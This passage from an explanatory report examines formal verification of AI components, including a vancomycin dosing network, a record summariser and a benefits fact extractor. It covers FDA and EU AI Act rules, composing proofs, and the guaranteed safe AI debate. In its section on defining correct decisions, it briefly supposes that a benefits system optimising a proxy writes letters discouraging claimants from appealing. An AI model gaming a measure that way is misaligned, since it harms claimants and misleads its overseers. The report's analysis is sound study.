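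In January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency still considers whether the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, including one produced by AI. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) adds that software that gives a specific treatment directive normally fails the conditions. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

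The dosing network would probably still need review, since a clinician can't reconstruct a dose from about 9,000 weights. A proof that the dose is below the limit would not change this, because it doesn't explain why the network chose 400 mg over 300. The summariser is more likely to fall outside the definition, depending on what its maker claims it does. This may be why hospitals can use language models to summarise records even though the FDA appears to have authorised no device based on generative AI.

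### Generative AI

The FDA is still deciding how to evaluate devices that generate text. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a statement of the evidence it will expect. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the discussion paper.

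According to the paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. Verifiers also work best on software of that kind. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that, according to the paper, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

The paper proposes an approach inspired by the training of doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests, then go through a clinical stage to confirm that it performs as intended. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* notes that the evaluation would cover the final device as users see it, not the general-purpose model inside it. This makes sense for the summariser, because its instructions and the records it can access affect what it leaves out. But benchmark results, like results from any sample, may not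 hold for wards that the benchmark doesn't represent.

### European rules for devices, courts and benefits

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as its manufacturer intends. Manufacturers must develop it according to the "state of the art", including verification and validation, and summarise the results in their technical file. The regulation doesn't mention formal proofs of a network's properties. If an error in the software's advice could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in the highest risk class, and an independent organisation called a notified body examines it before sale.

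The phrase "state of the art" could be read to include proofs. If makers of dosing networks routinely proved that their networks' doses stay within a limit, a notified body could ask why a new applicant had not done so. It currently has little established practice to cite.

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness is broader here than in the verification literature, because it includes resilience to faults and to inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. A developer may achieve it partly with backup systems. The article also requires measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate. A robustness proof could support a claim to comply with part of Article 15, but the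 article doesn't require one.

Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. A sampling bound fits this requirement better than a worst-case proof. For example, a benefits office could set a maximum error rate of 1% for its fact extractor and use the Clopper–Pearson formula to decide how many files to check.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, moved the start for stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Freshfields gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Applied to the kinds of system discussed so far, the dates are:

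| System | Why it is high-risk | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | administration of justice, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that a public authority uses to assess eligibility for benefits | essential public services, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Score that helps the police assess the risk of reoffending | law enforcement, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
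| Vancomycin dosing network | medical device that a notified body must assess | 2 August 2028 |

Software that only anonymises judgments or handles a court's internal messages is outside the justice category, because this doesn't affect how a judge decides. Other cases are less clear. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A benefits office might argue that its fact extractor only prepares the official's assessment, although an extractor that counts a bonus as monthly income can lead the official to refuse a valid claim. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

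Developers of court and benefits software normally assess their own compliance, so no outside body would ask to see a proof before a system went into use.

### Rules for judges and lawyers

Courts and professional bodies have mostly made the person who uses the software responsible for checking its output. The judicial guidance for England and Wales holds judges personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name, and advises against using chatbots for legal research or analysis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, tells lawyers to check the output of generative AI to a degree that depends on the tool and the task.

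Such a check is an answer check done by a person. A lawyer can easily catch an invented precedent by looking up the case, but would have to read the 2,000 pages behind a summary to notice that it leaves out one important letter.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, but not as the deciding factor. It required a written warning about the score's limitations, including that the developer keeps the method secret. A fairness verifier would need access to the formula, but the court did not require it.

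Draft Rule 707, which a committee of the US federal courts published for comment in 2025, could create more demand for technical evidence. It would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to a machine's output when no expert presents it. A party could then offer a proof about the network as evidence of reliability, and the other side could object that a robustness proof doesn't show the answer is correct.

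### The standard for formal methods

One international standard deals specifically with formal methods for neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to choose a method and use it to assess a network's robustness. It covers the main techniques behind today's verifiers, including solvers and reachable sets, and properties such as these:

| Property | Example for a dosing network |
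|---|---|
| Stability | the dose stays within a given range over a set of inputs |
| Sensitivity | a change of 0.1 °C changes the dose by at most 5 mg |
| Relevance | the inputs that most affect the dose are ones a doctor would consider relevant |
| Reachability | no allowed input leads to a dose above 1,000 mg |

The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so a manufacturer could follow it and prove stability only for changes too small to matter in a hospital. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

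European law offers a stronger incentive to follow harmonised standards. If a system meets a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system complies with the duties the standard covers. A standard for accuracy and robustness could therefore make formal proofs a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, without any change to the Act.

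The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, but the work is late. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm COBALT attributes the new deadlines to the unfinished standards and guidelines. CMS, another law firm, also mentions the slow creation of national authorities. Until the standards are ready, a developer who spends months on a proof or on tests can't know how far that work will count towards compliance.

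### How aviation treats proofs

Aviation regulators have more experience with formal methods. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, describes when a proof may replace some of the tests. It was written for ordinary programs, where engineers can trace requirements to particular lines of code, which they can't do for a trained network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied this problem in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) and published their report in 2023. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that a trained component does what it should. The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a short series of sensor readings. Maintenance staff can use the estimate to decide when to replace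 the part.

The properties included stability, so that a small sensor error can't greatly change the estimate, and monotonicity, so that signs of greater wear don't lead to a longer estimated life. For two series of readings x and x′, where x′ shows at least as much wear at every point, monotonicity means

f(x′) ≤ f(x)

where f is the estimated life. If the network predicts 200 hours for the current vibration, it must not predict 220 when the vibration increases and everything else stays the same.

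Several features of the task made such proofs easier. Each input is a physical quantity with a known range, so the engineers could specify X in units they understand. The output is a single number. The network is small and uses ReLUs. Engineers also know from physics which way the estimate should move as a part wears out. There is no embedding gap, because every vector in X stands for a set of readings.

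Collins Aerospace also contributed networks of this type to VNN-COMP as the benchmark collins-rul-cnn, so other teams can test their verifiers on a problem from industry. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that CORA and nnenum entered in 2025.

The vancomycin network closely resembles this example. Its inputs are five measurements with known ranges, and doctors could state similar requirements, such as that a higher drug concentration must never lead to a larger dose. The comparison doesn't extend to the summariser or the fact extractor. ForMuLA was a research project, so its proofs did not mean that the network was approved for use in aircraft.

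### Looking for verified systems in use

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, which it last updated on 4 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on it, up from 1,451 a year earlier. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives the same total, 76% of it in radiology. The typical authorised device therefore analyses images. Worst-case proofs for image analysis so far cover mostly tiny changes to the pixels.

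No known public summary of an authorised device cites a formal proof about its network. Le and Cao use FDA-approved devices from GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips to show why verification is urgent, but do not present them as verified. Kaulen and colleagues, writing about the field in general, say that deep-learning systems "largely lack formal guarantees", but they did not survey medical devices.

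The FDA's public summaries are too short to show whether an applicant submitted a proof. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the summaries of safety and effectiveness released with the 2025 update left out most of what applicants had submitted. It can also be hard to tell from public information whether a device uses a language model. In a 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA asked manufacturers to include suitable information in their summaries so that it could identify such devices in a later update. The Medical Futurist states that none of the authorised devices uses generative AI, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that this "appears" to be so.

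Courts and public offices leave even less of a record. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for the authorities, but will not require them to publish it. The clearest examples of formal methods in practical use concern rules and answers. They include the Catala work on French family benefits and the checks that Amazon sells, neither of which proves anything about a neural network.

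Companies may also verify networks privately, as an engineering check before release. A company with a proof would have some reason to advertise it, as AWS does with its 99% figure, so the lack of such announcements is weak evidence that proofs are rare. But publishing a proof also means publishing the ranges it covers, which could be used against the company in court. If a patient who weighed 105 kg were injured, their lawyer could point out that the manufacturer had proved the dose limit only for weights up to 100 kg.

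## Why a proof about one component does not cover the whole decision

A manufacturer's proof of the vancomycin dose limit would not cover the hospital's summariser or the clinician who approves the dose. The decision that affects a patient or claimant comes from the whole pipeline. Proving something about that decision requires showing that each component's output meets the conditions under which the next component's guarantee holds.

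### Joining two proofs

Engineers call this method assume-guarantee reasoning. Let ⟨A, M, G⟩ mean that if the input of component M satisfies A, its output satisfies G. The basic rule is

if ⟨A, M₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, M₂, G⟩, then ⟨A, M₁ followed by M₂, G⟩

The condition I is what the first component guarantees and what the second assumes. It is often a range of numbers.

The dosing network gets the drug concentration from a laboratory analyser, and the proof assumes that the reading is exact. Suppose the analyser guarantees only that its reading is within 10% of the true concentration. A patient at 15 units may then have a reading of 13.5. The proved property allows a dose that adds 6.5 units, which takes the patient to 21.5, above the limit of 20, even though the network and the analyser both meet their guarantees.

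The true concentration is at most r/0.9, so the hospital can verify a stricter property instead:

r/0.9 + κ · dose ≤ 20

This is still linear, so the same verifier can handle it. It also makes the permitted doses smaller. If the patient whose true value is 15 has a reading of 16.5, the next dose may add only 1.7 units, although 5 would have been safe. At readings of 18 or more, the patient may already be at the limit, so no dose is provably safe.

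Such conditions are easy to find for a single number. For larger systems, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding suitable assumptions as the main difficulty. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) splits a camera-steered vehicle into two parts. The first is the controller and the vehicle's motion, which standard tools can analyse. The second is the camera and its network, which are hard to analyse precisely. Engineers can then ask what they need to assume about the second part when analysing the first.

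*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole system and derives the property the network must have. It mentions only one earlier attempt, by Teuber and colleagues, to verify a physical system containing a neural network in this way. The vancomycin proof by Sirman and colleagues has the same structure. It starts from a limit on the concentration at all times and derives a limit on each dose.

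### Splitting a single network

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues (2025) apply the rule within a single network. Their tool, CoVeNN, splits the network into consecutive parts and verifies them one at a time, because verifiers can run out of memory on deep networks.

In one example, a small network's first output should always be larger than its second. CoVeNN cuts the network in two, and a quick calculation shows that the two values at the cut stay within ±5 and ±10. These ranges are too wide to prove the property for the second half. Sampled outputs of the first half reach only ±2 and ±4, so the true ranges lie in between. CoVeNN tries ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove these ranges, but the bounds it computes establish ±4 and ±7, which are narrow enough to prove the property for the second half.

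The experiments tested 140 robustness properties of seven networks, with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and a one-hour limit per property. CoVeNN, using NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, proved 95 of the properties. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11, though Duong and colleagues did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would. On the deepest network, with 110 layers, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties and the other two tools proved none.

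The method works because the values at the cut are numbers. The verifier proves ranges for the first half's outputs, then uses those ranges as the input set for the second half.

### Where the chain breaks

In the two example pipelines, most connections are of a different kind:

| Component | Best available guarantee | What it assumes | Who or what ensures this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter | proof for certain boxes of vectors | the message's vector lies in a box | nobody, since patients write freely |
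| Summariser | sampling bound on failures | records resemble those in the sample | nobody, though staff can monitor changes |
| Dosing network | proof of the dose limit | five correct values within the stated ranges, and an accurate drug model | software checks the ranges, the laboratory limits some errors |
| Clinician | none | the summary omits nothing that matters | nobody |
| Fact extractor | sampling bound or margin of error | files resemble past ones | nobody, though staff can monitor changes |
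| Rule engine | proof for every possible form | the form is correct | the extractor, with some probability |
| Risk score | proof of equal scores across nationalities | inputs within the stated ranges | software checks the ranges |
| Official | none | the form, the rule engine's result and the score are reliable | only partly the components before |

On the ward, the chain first breaks when a patient types a message, because of the embedding gap. It breaks again at the summariser, because the condition *I* that joins the summariser to the clinician would have to describe a set of acceptable summaries for each record, and nobody has formally defined that set.

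*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes contracts for systems that contain large general-purpose networks. Each component gets an explicit assumption and guarantee, and engineers verify the steps that translate one component's output into the next one's input. One suggested guarantee is a limit on the error of a component's estimates. The fact extractor could have such a contract for monthly income, because the error is the difference between two numbers. There is no comparable way to measure how far a summary is from the patient's true condition.

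In the benefits office, the guarantees for the extractor and the rule engine combine better, but the result is weaker than the proof about the rule engine, which covers every form. If the extractor fills in at most 1% of forms wrongly, the rule engine applies the statute to correct facts in at least 99% of cases. The guarantee for the pair is therefore statistical, even though the rule engine has a worst-case proof.

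### Adding up the failures

Suppose the office also uses a language model to write decision letters, so a claim passes through five components: the extractor, the rule engine, the risk score, the letter writer and the official. A component fails if it produces a wrong output from a correct input. If each component fails on at most 1% of claims, then at most 5% of claims are affected by any failure, even if the failures are related. Assuming that the failures are independent would only lower this bound to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

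The uncertainty about each limit also adds up. With the Clopper–Pearson formula, 528 claims without a failure establish a 1% limit at 99% confidence. Five such limits together give a 5% limit for the whole pipeline at 95% confidence. If the office instead checks the final decisions on 528 randomly chosen claims and finds no error, it gets a 1% limit for the pipeline at 99% confidence. Testing the components separately can still save work later, because if the office replaces the extractor, it may need to test only that component again. This is safe only if the new extractor's forms are similar to those on which the office tested the other components.

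The 5% limit also requires all five component limits to hold for the same population. Suppose five suppliers test one component each, and each sample leaves out a different tenth of the claimants, such as self-employed people or people without a fixed address. Every supplier can honestly report a failure rate of at most 1%. But a component might fail on everyone its supplier left out, so its limit for all claimants rises to 10.9% (the missing 10% plus 1% of the remaining 90%). The five limits then add up to 54.5%.

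Redundancy can reduce the total failure rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation from safety engineering, in which two independent components that do the same job rarely fail together. Two extractors that each fail on 1% of files would both fail on 0.01% if their failures were independent. If they fail on the same files, as two language models may, both still fail on 1%.

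### Defining a correct decision

A proof about the whole pipeline would need a formal definition of a good result. Dalrymple and colleagues describe, without giving formulas, what such a proof would involve for a system that diagnoses diseases. The specification requires precise diagnoses, insight into the causes and effective treatment recommendations. The system also needs a model of the human body and of environmental influences, because a recommendation is effective only if it helps the patient.

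They acknowledge that "harm" is hard to formalise. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can use a proxy that is easier to measure, but it may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the benefits office might define a lawful refusal as one that no tribunal overturns. A system trained to meet this definition could write letters that discourage people from appealing. Fewer of its refusals would then be overturned, even if they were no more lawful than before. Lawfulness also depends on open-textured terms, and no formula settles in advance how they apply.

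Some decisions need a specification for what happens after they are made. If the office discovers that its extractor has been counting bonuses as monthly income for a year, it needs a rule for deciding which refusals to reopen. Fact-checkers have a similar problem when new evidence contradicts a published verdict. Kekatos and colleagues found no formal specification of that step in any of the 121 works they reviewed.

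Specifying the result instead of each component can help. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safe behaviour for a self-driving car even if they can't define correct object recognition. A hospital could similarly require that no patient with a recorded penicillin allergy receives penicillin. The pharmacy's software can enforce this rule regardless of what the summariser wrote, as long as the allergy is in the structured part of the record.

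### New versions and human decisions

A retrained dosing network needs a new proof, unless the old proof covered a range of weights that includes the new weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues) speeds up repeated queries about the same network by reusing combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has already ruled out. Retraining may make some of those combinations possible, so the hospital can't reuse the old list of ruled-out combinations without rechecking it.

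Language models pose a harder problem because another company often runs them. If the supplier replaces the model behind the summariser, the hospital's failure limit no longer applies, and the hospital may not notice. The proof about the dosing network still holds because its weights and inputs are the same, but the clinician who reviews the dose now reads a different kind of summary.

The dosing proof covers the dose that the network proposes, which the clinician can change before the patient receives it. If the clinician doubles a dose and the concentration rises to 22 units, the patient is outside the range that the proof covers, so the proof does not apply to the network's next proposal. If the concentration stays below 20 units, the proof can apply again from the next measurement, provided that the concentration from the doubled dose has already peaked.

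People can also trust a system too much. Suppose, for illustration, that the summariser leaves out something important in 2% of summaries, and clinicians who routinely open the full record notice 90% of these omissions. They miss omissions in 0.2% of all summaries. A better model halves the omission rate to 1%, but the clinicians come to rely on it and notice only half of the omissions, so they now miss them in 0.5% of summaries. A hospital therefore has to measure the clinicians and the summariser together. A limit on the summariser's errors could make the outcome worse if clinicians stop checking because of it.

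### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees and that tests alone can't supply them. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

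The vancomycin system is a small example. Its world model is the drug model, its specification is the concentration limit, and Marabou and Rocq serve as the verifier.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, where engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

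Dickson considers medicine and biology even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are also missing. A map of one millionth of a human brain took years of work and filled 1.4 petabytes. He concludes that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats.

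Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by a known amount. For instance, if the drug model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each dose, a proof about 60 doses holds in reality with a probability of at least 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest a model that allows a set of behaviours and a proof that covers each of them. The insulin controller in *Glycemic Safety Tube* takes a similar approach, covering every meal up to a certain size. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

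A comment published with Dickson's essay says he attacks a stronger proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Proving that a DNA sequence can never hurt anybody might require a simulated body, but they also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and favours a mix of methods, but says many papers substantially over-claim.

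In the dosing example, a hospital can calculate a limit on the drug's concentration from the dose and the volume alone, without simulating cells, so Dickson's argument doesn't rule out useful proofs about patients. But the published proof assumed that patients swallow vancomycin, which is the kind of mismatch he warns about. Nobody has a similarly simple and cautious model for proving that a diagnosis is correct, so his objection is stronger for diagnosis.

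Researchers have continued to work on both the models and the proofs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created the Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as its first director. Its original plan was for AI systems to help experts write world models and specifications, then deliver solutions with proofs that a "gatekeeper" could check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that people can analyse formally, and cites methods for measuring how far such a model departs from its source. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and cautions that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors can spread into decisions and persist through later updates.

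AI may also make proofs much less work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of the specialised labour, while a checker of a few hundred lines confirms the results. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, their co-author Tegmark describes an automated tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His group then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The proof applies only to the code, so a user would have to run the code instead of the network, or prove that the two always agree, to benefit from it.

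Language models have been worse at joining proofs than at writing single ones. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Dafny specifications for programs with two to five interacting functions, and the models still did poorly. Newer models may do better. Even with a perfect proof writer, the hospital would still have to decide which property to prove, because a proof checker can't determine whether a formula captures what "effective treatment" means.

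### A verified limit around an unverified model

A hospital can leave the model unverified and pass its output through a shield, a small verified program that computes its own dose limit and either lowers any dose above that limit or calls a clinician. Engineers have to verify only a few lines of arithmetic, and they can replace the model without a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. They add that switching a system off can be dangerous, so it needs a trustworthy backup.

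For an intravenous dose, the shield's limit could be

dose ≤ (20 − c) · V

where c is the highest possible current concentration and V the smallest possible volume. The limit depends on how much the hospital knows about the patient:

| What the hospital knows | Largest dose |
|---|---|
| concentration exactly 12 mg/L, volume exactly 50 litres | 400 mg |
| concentration exactly 12 mg/L, volume at least 35 litres | 280 mg |
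| reading of 12 mg/L with an error of up to 10%, volume at least 35 litres | 233 mg |

A patient whose volume really is 50 litres and whose reading is exact could safely receive 400 mg but gets at most 233 mg in the third case. If that dose is too low to cure the infection, the shield meant to prevent overdoses has contributed to a different harm. Better measurements would reduce this risk, but a better dosing model would not, because the limit doesn't depend on the model.

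In the benefits office, the shield could allow an automatic decision only if it grants support and the claimant's income is clearly below 1,200. Officials would decide everything else. Suppose the extractor's margin of error is 40, as in the earlier example, and the office receives 1,000 claims a month. If 80 claims have an extracted income between 1,160 and 1,240 and another 300 have a higher one, officials have to read 380 files, which takes 190 hours at half an hour each. Some of the 80 people are entitled to support and have to wait for it. A wider margin would prevent more wrong grants but make more people wait.

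The shield also relies on the extractor, so it can still wrongly grant support if the true income lies outside the margin. But the computer can no longer refuse anyone on its own, and in this office a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant.

Some omissions from a summary can be ruled out by proof. The hospital could use ordinary software to copy the structured allergy list to the top of every summary, and prove that the software never drops an entry. The clinician would have a little more to read, and would still depend on the summariser to mention any allergic reaction that a nurse had described only in a free-text note.
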